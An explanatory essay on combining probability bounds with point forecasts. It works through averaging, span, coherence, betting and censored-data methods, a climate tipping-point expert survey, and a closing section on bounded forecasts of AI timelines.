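These experiments compared numbers with words, so they don't show whether a range would produce the same caution as a point forecast. A range such as "20% to 40%" might produce it, because it also makes the chance of failure plain. "Above 30%" seems less likely to do so, because it leads people to think of reasons why a plan would succeed.

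### What the asker can do

A speaker who chooses to say "above 30%" probably has in mind a number not far above 30% and may want the listener to take the event seriously. The listener can infer much less if somebody else suggested 30%. Teigen gives the example of a climate scientist who answers an implausible estimate with a "less than" statement. The scientist may think the expected rise is large, but the statement can sound callous when someone quotes it without the question. A listener therefore needs to know where the threshold came from.

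An asker can remove this ambiguity by fixing the threshold, which threshold scores also require. The answer is then easier to interpret but less informative, as the first row of the table shows. The asker may need further questions at 50% and 70% to narrow the range. "Is the chance above or below 30%?" is probably a better question than "Is the chance above 30%?", because people agree more readily with "more than" statements than with equivalent "less than" ones.

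If an asker requests both a lower and an upper limit, the speaker can't choose a direction, and the listener has a reason to consider why the event might happen and why it might not. The listener could still focus on either end of the range, so the asker should also request a best guess if the speaker has one.

A listener who hears only "above 30%" can ask for the upper limit. If the speaker replies "about 45%", the range shrinks from 70 points to 15.

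## Methods for combining bounds with point forecasts

Suppose a collector asks four people how likely a bill is to become law this year and wants to combine their answers into one forecast. Asha says 40%, Bruno says "above 30%", Clara says "20% to 35%" and Dev says "below 50%". No probability fits all four answers, because Asha's 40% is outside Clara's range.

Most research on combining forecasts does not deal with panels that mix bounds and point forecasts. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit et al., 2019) reviewed the methods for combining forecasts and found no consensus on which is best. Its framework covers single estimates and full probability distributions, and a bound such as "above 30%" is neither. Most ways of combining bounds with point forecasts therefore adapt rules designed for other cases.

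| Forecaster | Forecast | Lower limit | Upper limit | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Bruno | above 30% | 30% | 100% | 65% |
| Clara | 20–35% | 20% | 35% | 27.5% |
| Dev | below 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Average | | 22.5% | 56.25% | 39.4% |

### Replacing each bound with a number

The simplest method is to average the midpoints, which gives 39.4%. That figure looks reasonable only because two bad guesses cancel out. A forecaster who believes 40% could honestly say either "above 30%", which the collector would record as 65%, or "below 50%", which would be recorded as 25%. If Dev had also said "above 30%", the average would have been 49.4%.

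A collector can do better by guessing the number behind each bound, which is often close to the threshold when speakers choose their own thresholds. If Bruno and Dev each named the nearest multiple of ten, their numbers would average 35% and 45% respectively, and the panel's average would fall to 36.9%. That guess would be wrong if the collector had set the thresholds.

### Averaging the limits

Averaging the lower limits and the upper limits separately gives a range of 22.5% to 56.25%. Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, says the theoretical rationale for such averages is unclear. They do have a simple meaning if each forecaster has an exact probability within their limits, because the average of the four probabilities must then lie in this range.

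Bruno's and Dev's directional forecasts make this range more than four times as wide as the 30% to 37.5% that Asha and Clara alone would give, although neither forecast contradicts that narrower range. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub at first averaged its teams' limits, but it avoided this problem because, as Konek describes, the teams submitted ranges with two limits.

The median is less sensitive to a missing limit. The panel's median is 25% if the four numbers are as low as possible (40%, 30%, 20% and 0%) and 45% if they are as high as possible (40%, 100%, 35% and 50%), so it must lie between these values. This range would be the same if Bruno's upper limit were 60% instead of 100%.

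Averaging can also give too moderate a forecast when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%, see independent evidence, and each move to "70% to 80%". The average is also 70% to 80%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would arrive at 84% to 94%. Moving from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by 2.33, and moving from 50% to 80% multiplies them by 4. Someone with both pieces of evidence would apply that multiplication twice.

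Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove a general version of this for forecasters who give exact probabilities. Even if each forecaster makes perfect use of their own information, no weighted average that includes all their forecasts can be the best forecast obtainable from them. Combining the evidence itself would be ideal, but a collector usually sees only the forecasts. If both forecasters had seen the same evidence, 70% to 80% would be right.

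### Overlap and span

The three bounds overlap between 30% and 35%. This range is the right answer if each bound is a known fact about the same quantity, as when three people report limits on the share of red marbles in a bag. But forecasters' bounds describe their own opinions, which can differ even if everyone reports theirs accurately. Asha's 40% falls outside the overlap, so the method ignores the panel's only exact forecast.

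The overlap is also narrowest when forecasters come closest to contradicting each other. If Clara had said "20% to 31%", the overlap would have been 30% to 31%, which looks very precise. If she had said "20% to 25%", there would have been no overlap. Nau objects that adding forecasters can only shrink the overlap, and that it reflects only the most extreme opinions.

The opposite approach is to take the span, the smallest range that contains every forecast. For Asha and Clara the span is 20% to 40%. For all four it is 0% to 100%, because Dev's forecast allows 0% and Bruno's allows 100%. Nau objects that a span can only grow, and that it reflects the least informative opinions.

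Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, defend the span as a starting point for people who want to investigate a question together. Following Levi, they argue that such a group should set aside whatever its members dispute. A group with more opinions has less common ground, so they accept that the range grows as opinions are added. They think the group should narrow the range by gathering evidence, because averaging opinions adds no new information. This is a good reason for a committee to begin with the span, but it doesn't help a collector who needs a forecast before more evidence can be gathered.

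A span also gives every member the same influence. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, point out that one expert with an unsupported view can submit a number close to 0% or 100% and make the group's range almost useless, for example 1% to 99%. Giving some members no weight would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which members to exclude.

If a group that bets together buys at the low end of the span and sells at the high end, no member will think the group made a bad trade. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* describes a similar rule, taking the lowest expert's figure, as a "prudential" way of pooling. With this approach, however, the group of four forecasters would never pay anything for a ticket on the bill.

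### What a rule preserves

Researchers often judge these rules by the properties they preserve, such as whether the combined forecast is the same when forecasters learn something before or after the collector combines their answers. Suppose two forecasters give a bill a 20% and a 50% chance of passing, and both then hear of a committee vote that is four times as likely if the bill will pass as if it won't. Their forecasts rise to 50% and 80%, which average 65%. If the collector averages first, the combined forecast starts at 35% and the same news raises it to 68%.

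The geometric mean of the odds passes this test, giving 67% in either order. The span also passes, moving from 20–50% to 50–80%. *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* (Stewart and Ojea Quintana) extends the result for spans to some other ways of revising beliefs.

Another test is whether the rule preserves a probability that all the forecasters agree on. Suppose two forecasters both give a football team a 50% chance of winning, but one puts a draw at 40% and a loss at 10%, and the other reverses those figures. If the collector takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to total 100%, the chance of a win rises to about 56%. An ordinary average keeps it at 50%, as does the span.

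No standard rule that produces a single number passes both tests. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that the span passes both, which is their main argument for it. But a rule passes more easily if it commits the group to very little, and a rule that always gave 0% to 100% would also pass the first test.

The span includes averages of the members' opinions, so it can lose a shared judgement that two events are unrelated, as in Levi's example. To avoid this, Elkin and Pettigrew propose keeping only the opinions that members hold, so a panel at 20% and 50% has those two numbers and nothing between them. The panel then keeps every shared judgement, but it still has no single forecast.

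### Changing the forecasts as little as possible

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, deal with forecasters who contradict themselves or answer only some of the questions. Suppose three people forecast a tax rise, a spending cut, and both happening together:

| | Tax rise | Spending cut | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 75% | 20% | – |
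| Second person | 60% | – | 40% |
| Third person | – | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 67.5% | 10% | 20% |

Each person's forecasts are consistent, but the averages aren't, because the tax rise and spending cut can't be more likely to happen together than the spending cut is to happen at all. Predd and colleagues use a principle from Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi, which picks the consistent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from the original forecasts. This leaves the tax rise at 67.5% and puts the spending cut and "both" at 15% each.

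This calculation becomes very slow when there are many related events. Predd and colleagues speed it up by correcting the forecasts for at most three events at a time, such as two events and their combination, and going through these groups repeatedly until the numbers settle. This took about ten seconds for 1,598 forecasts, compared with several hours for an earlier method.

Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set of probabilities never makes their total Brier score worse, whatever the outcome. The move brings them closer to every consistent set, including the actual outcome written as ones and zeros. In all five panels that Predd and colleagues studied, the method also scored better than simple averaging.

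The same principle can apply to bounds. The collector chooses the probability for the bill that minimizes the sum of the squared changes forecasters would have to make to accept it. At 37.5%, Asha moves down 2.5 points and Clara moves up 2.5 points from the top of her range, while Bruno and Dev don't have to move. The sum is 2 × 2.5² = 12.5, and any other probability gives a larger one. At 35%, for example, Asha would have to move 5 points, for a sum of 25.

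The guarantee about Brier scores becomes weaker. It still holds if Clara's forecast is treated as 35%, because replacing both 40% and 35% with 37.5% improves the average score whether or not the bill passes. But Clara never gave 35% as her forecast, and the improvement is less than 0.001.

A more serious weakness is that Bruno's and Dev's answers have no effect on the result. It would still be 37.5% if they had said nothing, or if a hundred more people had said "above 30%". Clara's lower limit also has no effect, so "20% to 35%" counts the same as "below 35%". If Asha dropped out, the method wouldn't give a single forecast, because every probability from 30% to 35% would fit the remaining answers equally well.

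Another objection, from Elkin and Pettigrew, is that the principle's result can change when the collector adds probabilities that the forecasts already imply. Xia thinks there is a 10% chance that the sea will rise by less than 1 cm in ten years and a 30% chance that it will rise by 1 to 2 cm. Yoaav puts the chance of 1 to 2 cm at 50% and of more than 2 cm at 40%. Making these forecasts consistent with the smallest squared change gives 14%, 42% and 44% for the three outcomes. But Xia's forecasts imply a 60% chance of more than 2 cm, and Yoaav's imply a 10% chance of less than 1 cm. If the collector includes these two figures, the result becomes 10%, 40% and 50%, although neither forecaster has changed their mind.

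Pettigrew (2022) examines four existing proposals for such cases and rejects them all. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an alternative, which is to fill in each person's missing probabilities as evenly as their other answers allow and then combine the completed forecasts. For the bill, this would turn "above 30%" and "below 50%" each into 50%, and "20% to 35%" into 35%, for an average of 43.75%. This is higher than the result of any other single-number method so far, because the rule moves every vague forecast towards 50%.

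### Letting the forecasters bet

A bound can also be read as a limit order, an instruction to buy below a certain price or to sell above one. For a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes, the panel's orders are:

| | Will buy at up to | Will sell at or above |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| Bruno | 30 cents | – |
| Clara | 20 cents | 35 cents |
| Dev | – | 50 cents |

Only Asha and Clara can trade, at a price between 35 and 40 cents, so the market's implied probability is between 35% and 40%. If they traded only one ticket and then left, the remaining orders would be Bruno's at 30 cents and Dev's at 50 cents. Anyone who later looked only at those orders would see a range of 30% to 50%.

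The market treats Bruno's forecast of "above 30%" cautiously, as an offer to pay no more than 30 cents. If he thinks the chance is 70%, he should gladly buy at 40 cents. A forecaster with real money at stake would raise his offer, so a directional forecast gives less information than a trader's offers would.

Nau calculates the price two experts would reach by betting with each other. One starts with a probability range of 20% to 30% for an event and the other with 40% to 50%, so the first sells bets on the event to the second. As the bets add up, each has more to lose, so the seller demands a higher price and the buyer offers a lower one. They settle at 36.52%, although neither has changed their mind about the event. The price is closer to 40% than to 30% because Nau assumes that the second expert tolerates twice as much risk.

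For the type of risk aversion Nau assumes, the final price is a weighted geometric mean of the odds, with more weight on the person who tolerates more risk. Combining Asha's 40% with Clara's upper limit of 35% gives 37.5% if they tolerate risk equally, and 38.3% if Asha tolerates twice as much risk as Clara. A forecaster's weight in the market therefore depends on their risk tolerance, which may have little to do with how much they know.

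Nau adds that the gap between a person's buying and selling prices may be strategic. Clara might refuse to trade between 20 and 35 cents because her belief is imprecise, or because she suspects that anyone who wants to trade with her knows something she doesn't. The collector can't tell from her prices which reason applies.

In another method from the same paper, the experts all bet against a single opponent instead of each other, and each expert can lose only a limited amount. This limit gives the opponent a reason to bet with every expert whose range excludes her own probability. Without it, she would always bet with whoever offered the best price, so only the tightest bounds would matter, as in the overlap method.

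Suppose each of the four forecasters will risk $100. Asha can buy 250 tickets at 40 cents. Clara would lose 65 cents on every ticket she sold at 35 cents if the bill passed, so she can sell about 154. The panel's combined forecast is the probability at which an opponent would expect to gain least:

- An opponent who thinks the chance is 35% expects to gain 250 × 5 cents = $12.50 by selling to Asha, and nothing from Clara.
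- An opponent who thinks it is 40% expects to gain 154 × 5 cents = $7.70 by buying from Clara, and nothing from Asha.

For probabilities in between, the gain also falls in between, so the combined forecast is 40%. The opponent can make a certain profit of $7.70 by buying Clara's tickets and selling them to Asha. Nau uses this profit, about 1.9% of the $400 at stake, to measure how much the panel contradicts itself.

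The panel's forecast can depend heavily on the stakes. If Asha would risk only $50, an opponent at 35% would expect to gain $6.25, and the panel's forecast would jump from 40% to 35%. Forecasters can reduce such jumps by giving several limits with different stakes. For example, Clara might risk all her money on "below 45%" but only a third of it on "below 35%". When the experts agree, the method produces their shared forecast, and it gives the same answer whether they learn something before or after pooling. Its main drawback is that it needs much more information than most forecasters provide.

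### Treating bounds as censored data

Medical trials often end while some patients are still alive. Statisticians then know only that these patients survived past the end of the trial, and they call the survival times censored. If Bruno has an exact probability in mind but reports only "above 30%", that probability is censored in the same way, because we know only that it is higher than 30%.

To use this approach, the collector first assumes something about how forecasters' numbers vary. Suppose they follow a bell curve around an unknown centre m, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so that about two thirds of forecasters are within 10 points of the centre. The likelihood is a measure of how well each possible centre explains the answers:

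L(m) = f(40) × [1 − F(30)] × [F(35) − F(20)] × F(50)

Here f(40) is the curve's height, or density, at 40%, and F(x) is the probability that a forecaster's number is below x. Asha's exact forecast contributes a density, while each bound contributes the probability that a number falls within it. Bruno's bound therefore contributes the probability of a number above 30%. The table shows the calculation for three possible centres.

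| Answer | Centre at 30% | Centre at 36% | Centre at 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| above 30% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 20–35% | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| below 50% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Product | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0062 |

The likelihood is highest at 36%, and any standard deviation from 5 to 20 points gives about the same estimate. With a much smaller standard deviation, the estimate moves towards 37.5%, the value that minimizes the squared change. Predd and colleagues note a similar connection for their method, which finds the most likely consistent forecasts if each reported number is a true one plus random noise.

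Unlike the smallest squared change, this method uses every answer and measures how much information each one adds. Near the best estimate, Clara's range adds about 0.8 times as much information as a point forecast, Bruno's bound about half as much and Dev's about a quarter. Dev's adds the least because almost everyone in a group centred on 36% would forecast below 50%. The estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, compared with 5 if all four had given exact numbers.

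The calculation assumes that the choice of threshold carries no information. This is reasonable if the collector chose the thresholds, but usually wrong if the forecasters did. If ten more people join the panel and all say "above 30%", the estimate rises to 43%, because a centre near 30% would probably put some of the eleven forecasts below it. But if forecasters always name the nearest multiple of ten, the forecasts of Bruno and the newcomers are between 30% and 40%, Dev's is between 40% and 50%, and the estimate is about 36%.

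Reading the bounds this way changes the original panel's estimate only from 36% to 37%, because Bruno's and Dev's forecasts point in opposite directions. The assumption matters much more when most directional forecasts point the same way. A collector who doesn't know where the thresholds came from should calculate the estimate both ways.

The method also assumes that every forecaster has an exact probability in mind, which may not be true of Clara. It estimates the centre of those probabilities, not the probability that best uses everything the forecasters know. If they have seen different evidence, that best probability may be further from 50% than any of their forecasts.

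### Ignorance and disagreement

A pooled range can be wide because the forecasters are individually vague or because they disagree, and most of these methods don't show which. Suppose one pair of forecasters says exactly 20% and exactly 40%, while in another pair both say "20% to 40%". The span is 20% to 40% for both pairs. Averaging the limits gives 20% to 40% for the second pair but exactly 30% for the first, which hides their disagreement. The width of an averaged range is always the average width of the individual ranges, so the width of nearly 34 points for Asha, Bruno, Clara and Dev comes entirely from the vagueness of their answers, not from the conflict between Asha and Clara.

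Whether a group's members disagree or are all vague affects what the group should do next. Members who disagree can compare their reasons and may find that one of them has seen a poll the other missed, while members who are all vague for the same reason probably need new evidence. The difference can also affect decisions directly, as it did with the American insurers' premiums.

The collector can separate disagreement from vagueness by asking everyone for a best guess as well as their limits. The spread of the best guesses measures disagreement, and the average width of the ranges measures vagueness. This doesn't work for people who have no best guess, and forcing them to name one would make some of their vagueness look like disagreement.

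Pooling a range that already combines several forecasts can make disagreement between experts look like vagueness in their individual forecasts. Suppose a committee's two members forecast 10% and 50%, and the committee publishes the range "10% to 50%". A newspaper averages each limit with another expert's forecast of 30% and prints "20% to 40%". Readers will probably think the experts were vague, although all three gave exact numbers, which average 30%. The committee could have prevented this by publishing its members' forecasts alongside the range.

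## Tests of combined ranges

Most tests of rules for combining ranges use ranges for quantities, because researchers can check whether the combined range contains the true value. They usually ask for 90% ranges, and the ranges people give are usually too narrow. A good rule therefore has to correct for this overconfidence as well as combine the ranges.

Suppose five people give 90% ranges for the length of a river that is really 2,100 km long.

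| | Lower limit (km) | Upper limit (km) | Contains 2,100 km? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 400 | 1,000 | No |
| Second person | 900 | 1,300 | No |
| Third person | 1,000 | 1,800 | No |
| Fourth person | 1,400 | 2,200 | Yes |
| Fifth person | 2,300 | 3,200 | No |
| Average | 1,200 | 1,900 | No |
| Median | 1,000 | 1,800 | No |
| Quartiles | 900 | 2,200 | Yes |
| Span | 400 | 3,200 | Yes |

The averaged range is 700 km wide, the same as the average width of the five ranges. It can outperform them only if it is better centred, which happens when some people guess too high and others too low. Here most people guess too low, so the averaged range misses the true value. The quartiles rule uses the lower quartile of the lower limits and the upper quartile of the upper limits, so it widens the range but ignores the most extreme answers.

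### How often the combined range is right

Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, proposed the quartiles rule and compared it with other rules on two existing data sets. In the first, 33 German bank traders and 62 students gave 90% ranges for quantities such as the weight of an empty Boeing 747. Their individual ranges contained the true value only 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics and finance. In the second, 25 American students gave 80% ranges for quantities such as the price of a car.

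Park and Budescu repeatedly put people into random groups of up to 64 and combined each group's ranges. In the first data set, ranges combined by the average or the median contained the true value far less than 90% of the time, even for the largest groups. The span reached 100%, and the quartiles rule fell in between. In the second data set, the average and the median never exceeded 65%, while the quartiles rule reached 81.5% with eight people, close to the 80% target, and 83% with sixteen.

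They also tested probability averaging, which treats each range as a bell curve, averages the curves' probabilities and finds new limits from the average. In the first data set, it corrected overconfidence well in one subject and overcorrected in the other. In the second data set, it also stayed below 65%.

In the first data set, the quartiles rule improved little once groups had more than about four people. The span kept widening as people joined, until it was too wide to be useful. Park and Budescu illustrated this on two questions with a version of the interval score. The span's score worsened quickly as groups grew, while the quartiles rule and the median scored best.

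The quartiles rule did worse when people were only slightly overconfident. In a third data set, business students gave 90% ranges for the future prices of 40 stocks, and 82% of the ranges contained the price. With groups of four or more, the quartiles rule's ranges contained the price more than 90% of the time, and with groups of eight the span contained 99.4% of the prices. The median came closest to 90%. Park and Budescu therefore recommend the quartiles rule when most people are very overconfident, the median when they are only slightly so, and perhaps the span when only a few people are available.

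### Choosing a rule for a particular group

In *Combining Interval Forecasts*, Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017) reached a similar conclusion using simulations and forecasts from professionals. The best rule depended on how overconfident the forecasters were and how correlated their errors were. In an early version of the work, 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm gave 90% ranges for financial quantities. Averaged ranges were still too narrow with groups of 20. The span contained nearly every outcome, but its midpoint moved further from the truth as the group grew.

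Shared errors limit what a combination rule can correct. If five analysts all rely on the same report, their ranges will be similar, so the average will be as overconfident as each analyst's range, and even the span will be only slightly wider. Their errors are more likely to cancel if they rely on different evidence.

A collector can also drop some limits before averaging the rest. Dropping the lowest lower limits and the highest upper limits narrows the combined range, which suits forecasters whose ranges are too wide. Dropping the highest lower limits and the lowest upper limits widens it, which suits overconfident forecasters, whose ranges are too narrow. Dropping both the highest and lowest limits of each kind removes outliers without deliberately changing the width.

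*A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) compared these rules on forecasts of American deaths that 36 teams sent to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The table gives average interval scores for 95% ranges, where lower scores are better.

| Rule | 22 states with the fewest deaths | 25 states in between | Four hardest-hit states and the whole country |
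|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 175 | 948 | 11,872 |
| Median | 85 | 570 | 13,598 |
| Average without the highest and lowest 30% of each limit | 88 | 554 | 13,255 |
| Average with the fifth of limits that narrow it most removed | 183 | 1,056 | 11,123 |
| Span | 843 | 4,604 | 21,072 |

The median's score was half the average's in the states with the fewest deaths, probably because a few teams' forecasts were far from the rest. But the median did worse than the average in the hardest-hit places, though that group contained only five series of forecasts. The span did much worse than the average in all three groups.

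These studies suggest that a collector who knows nothing about a group's past accuracy should usually use the median to combine ranges for quantities. The quartiles rule is better if earlier answers show that the group's ranges are far too narrow.

### Groups that answered in different formats

Scores for one group's point forecasts and another group's ranges for quantities aren't comparable, because a Brier score has no units and an interval score for a stock price is in dollars. One solution is to calculate, for each group, the percentage of members that the combined forecast beats on that group's own score.

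The business students who forecast stock prices also estimated the probability that each stock would end above $20, so combined ranges can be compared with combined probabilities. The average probability from 32 randomly chosen students scored at least as well as 77% of individual students, and the median probability at least as well as 87%. The averaged 70% ranges of 16 students beat 78% of individuals. Combining helped most with 90% ranges and least with 50% ranges, with 70% ranges and point forecasts in between.

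The percentage of members that a combined answer beats measures how much the group gains from combining, and a high figure doesn't show that the format is more accurate. Suppose most members of one group give terrible ranges and everyone in another gives excellent point forecasts. The first group's combined range could beat 90% of its members and still be less useful than the second group's combined forecast, which might beat only 60% of its own.

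### What carries over to ranges of probability

These tests require knowing the true value, and nobody learns the true probability of an event. A collector therefore can't calculate how often probability ranges contain the true probability, or learn whether the median or the quartiles rule suits the group better. Most such ranges also have no stated confidence, so there is no 90% target to compare them with.

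Treating the event as a quantity, 1 if it happens and 0 if not, doesn't solve the problem. Song, Wang and Kong (2026) point out in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* that forecasters at 60% and 90% would then both have a median of 1. Similarly, forecasters at 15% and 85% would both give an 80% range of 0 to 1.

Song and colleagues also study how to turn ranges for a quantity into a single prediction. They prove that when the quantity has known limits, such as 0 and 1, no rule for combining 80% ranges from two or more experts has a better worst case than always predicting the midpoint of those limits. This holds even if each additional expert's information adds no more than the last one's. Much narrower ranges give the best worst case, at about 37% confidence for two experts and 17% for ten. Typical groups may do much better than the worst case.

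Averaging may also affect probabilities differently. If two people's errors about a river's length are in opposite directions, they partly cancel when the estimates are averaged, but an average of probabilities can be too moderate when forecasters have different evidence. The rules affect the width of probability ranges in the same way, and the span still tends to become too wide to be useful.

### Asking climate scientists for ranges

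Kriegler and colleagues provide the closest precedent for combining ranges of probability under deep uncertainty, where evidence and models don't single out one probability. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, surveyed 52 experts in 2005 and 2006 about tipping points, where a small amount of extra warming could cause a disproportionately large change. The main results cover five events:

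- the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation collapses, with the flow of deep water between Greenland and Scotland falling by at least 80%
- the Greenland ice sheet mostly melts
- the West Antarctic ice sheet breaks up, leaving an archipelago
- at least half of the Amazon rainforest becomes seasonal forest, savannah or grassland
- the Pacific climate shifts towards conditions like those of El Niño, its periodic warm phase.

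The experts considered three paths for global temperature up to 2200, with warming since 2000 of less than 2°C, 2–4°C or more than 4°C. They estimated the chance that each path would trigger each event, which meant starting the change or making it inevitable. An ice sheet can take centuries to melt after that point.

The questionnaire first asked whether the event was more likely to be triggered than not. Experts then ruled out any phrases on the UN climate panel's likelihood scale that didn't fit their beliefs, and gave conservative lower and upper limits, which the researchers interpreted as buying and selling prices for a bet. The computer checked the answers for consistency, and experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

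Experts chose the events they knew about and could decline to give probabilities. Nine experts gave none, leaving 43. The researchers preferred ranges to single numbers partly because asking about a disaster can make it seem more likely. With a range, an expert could use the upper limit to express concern and a lower limit of zero to express doubt.

### Wide ranges that disagreed

A third of the ranges covered at least half of the probability scale, and several covered almost all of it. The median range in the American dementia survey was only 20 points wide.

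The experts also disagreed with each other. Even for warming below 2°C, some put the chance of triggering the loss of Greenland's ice as high as 90%. Another thought the world could probably still avoid this loss in 2200, however much it had warmed. On El Niño, the experts split into two groups at higher levels of warming. Some relied on comparisons of climate models that showed no consistent trend, and others on the models that best reproduced the Pacific's present climate.

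The ranges were still informative, because a range with an upper limit close to 100% can have a useful lower limit. Experts gave a lower limit of zero in 71% of cases for the lowest warming, 33% for 2–4°C and 10% for more than 4°C. For more than 4°C, most experts gave every event a lower limit of 10% or more, and most gave Greenland and the Amazon a lower limit of 50% or more.

### From individual ranges to 16% and 56%

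Kriegler and colleagues tested several rules for combining the ranges, including one of Nau's betting methods. They chose to average the lower limits and the upper limits separately because outliers affected that rule least. For each event, they used only the experts who had rated their own knowledge of it most highly, with some adjustments for the ice sheets and forests.

They had no past scores to judge the experts by and considered equal weights hard to defend, so they also let each expert's weight vary, first from half to one and a half times an equal share, then from zero to twice an equal share. In each case, they chose the weights that made the combined lower limit as low as possible and the upper limit as high as possible.

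Suppose four experts give lower limits of 0%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Equal weights give a combined lower limit of 20%. The narrower variation in weights lowers this to 12.5%, and the wider one to 5%, the average of the two lowest limits. With an even number of experts, the wider variation averages the lower half of the lower limits and the upper half of the upper limits. The resulting range is more cautious than an ordinary average but less extreme than the span, which would start at 0% here.

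The next step was to calculate the chance of triggering at least one event. If two events have chances of 20% and 30%, the chance of at least one is 44% if they are independent. If the first event doubles the chance of the second to 60%, both happen 20% × 60% = 12% of the time, and the chance of at least one is 20% + 30% − 12% = 38%. Events that make each other more likely tend to happen together, which leaves more cases where none happens.

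The researchers therefore asked how much triggering one event would raise or lower the chance of another. They combined these answers with the ranges for the separate events to find limits on the chance that at least one would happen. The table shows the lower limits.

| Warming since 2000 | Equal weights | Most cautious weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| More than 4°C | 69% | 56% |

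The published headline figures of 0.16 and 0.56 come from the last column. They are directional forecasts of "above 16%" and "above 56%", because the upper limit was 100% in every case except one, where it was 86%. The researchers repeated the calculation for many combinations of individual experts' answers. The ranges based on the most cautious weights contained the results for at least 96% of the combinations.

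A directional forecast like this is enough for some decisions. A precaution worth taking if the chance is above 10% would be worth taking with 2–4°C of warming, even with the most cautious weights. One worth taking only if the chance is above 50% would be clearly justified only with more than 4°C. Kriegler and colleagues noted that climate catastrophes had much lower probabilities in some economic models. In one model, the chance of losing a quarter of the world's output was 1.2% for 2.5°C of warming. The comparison is loose, because triggering a tipping point need not cause a loss that large.

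### Criticisms of the survey

Experts who were already worried about tipping points may have been more willing to take part. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that such varied answers don't suggest a like-minded group. The variety makes a strong bias less likely, but a group can disagree widely and still be too worried on average.

Lam and Majszak (2022), in *Climate tipping points and expert judgment*, point out that the questionnaire encouraged wide ranges. To make experts more cautious, it asked them to imagine a colleague judging their work 20 years later. They say this reduces overconfidence but replaces it with a preference for conservative answers, which is also a value judgement. The width of a range therefore reflects the instructions as well as the expert's belief. Researchers could measure whether such an instruction had made ranges for quantities too wide, but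 they have nothing to compare these probability ranges with.

The choice of weights also has a large effect. For 2–4°C of warming, changing the weights cuts the lower limit from 36% to 16% with the same expert answers. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance itself. The 16% limit is safer for someone who wants a minimum that few experts would dispute, but 36% is probably a better summary of the group's average lower limit.

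Some later users needed a single number. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) describes an economic model that converts experts' probabilities of tipping by a distant date into rates at which tipping might happen. It notes that the experts differ considerably. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) warns that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly when experts disagree too much about probabilities, and suggests methods for finding decisions that work across many possibilities.

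### Other estimates of the same events

An earlier survey gave similar results for the Atlantic circulation. Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, five of whom also took part in the later survey, so the two surveys aren't fully independent. Those who thought a shutdown possible put its chance by 2100 at 0–20% for less than 2°C of warming, 0–60% for 2–4°C and 5–95% for 4–8°C.

In 2022, Lam and Majszak described the 2009 survey as one of the few systematic surveys of experts on tipping points and their interactions. Later researchers have often reused its answers. Lam and Majszak give the example of Wunderling and colleagues, who used the experts' estimates of how events affect each other in a simplified model of tipping cascades.

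Other recent assessments don't ask experts for probability ranges. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024) runs a model of four of the five systems with 11,000 combinations of settings for each temperature path. The tipping risk is the percentage of runs in which at least one system tips. The result is a single number that depends on which settings the researchers included and how often they sampled each one. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* instead grades its confidence that a system has a tipping point, with high confidence for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets.

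According to Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, both ice sheets likely have a tipping point at around 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. That is about 0.9°C above the level in 2000, so it falls within the lowest of the three paths in the 2009 survey. If the estimate is right, that path could trigger both events, although the survey's most cautious lower limit for it was 0%. The survey's forecast still wouldn't be wrong, because a range from 0% to 100% fits any outcome.

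No one can soon test the more informative forecast of "above 56%" either. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) explains that researchers can't check the reliability of uncertainty estimates for a real tipping event until it has happened. Kriegler and colleagues add that triggering can be hard to observe. Even a clear result would be only one outcome, far too little to show whether averaging the limits was better than taking the median or the span.

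## Bounds in forecasts of AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability or change the world in some way. Researchers asked the climate experts for ranges, but people who forecast AI often choose bounds themselves, and they use similar words to mean quite different things.

### "At least 10%" by 2036

In May 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, was about to make the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities. To explain why, Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. The term refers to AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

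Karnofsky was "fairly (not highly) confident" that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. Both bounds describe the forecast's resilience, because they limit where it would settle after further study. They are therefore closer to a range for a quantity than to a bounded forecast.

If "highly confident" means 95% and "fairly confident" means 75%, Karnofsky would give a 75% chance to a final figure of 10% or more, 20% to one between 1% and 10%, and 5% to a lower one. A consistent forecaster's current forecast is the probability-weighted average of the figures they might settle on, and the lowest average that fits is 0.75 × 10% + 0.20 × 1% = 7.7%. The two statements of confidence alone would therefore allow a current forecast below 10%, but Karnofsky also says he currently thinks the probability is at least 10%.

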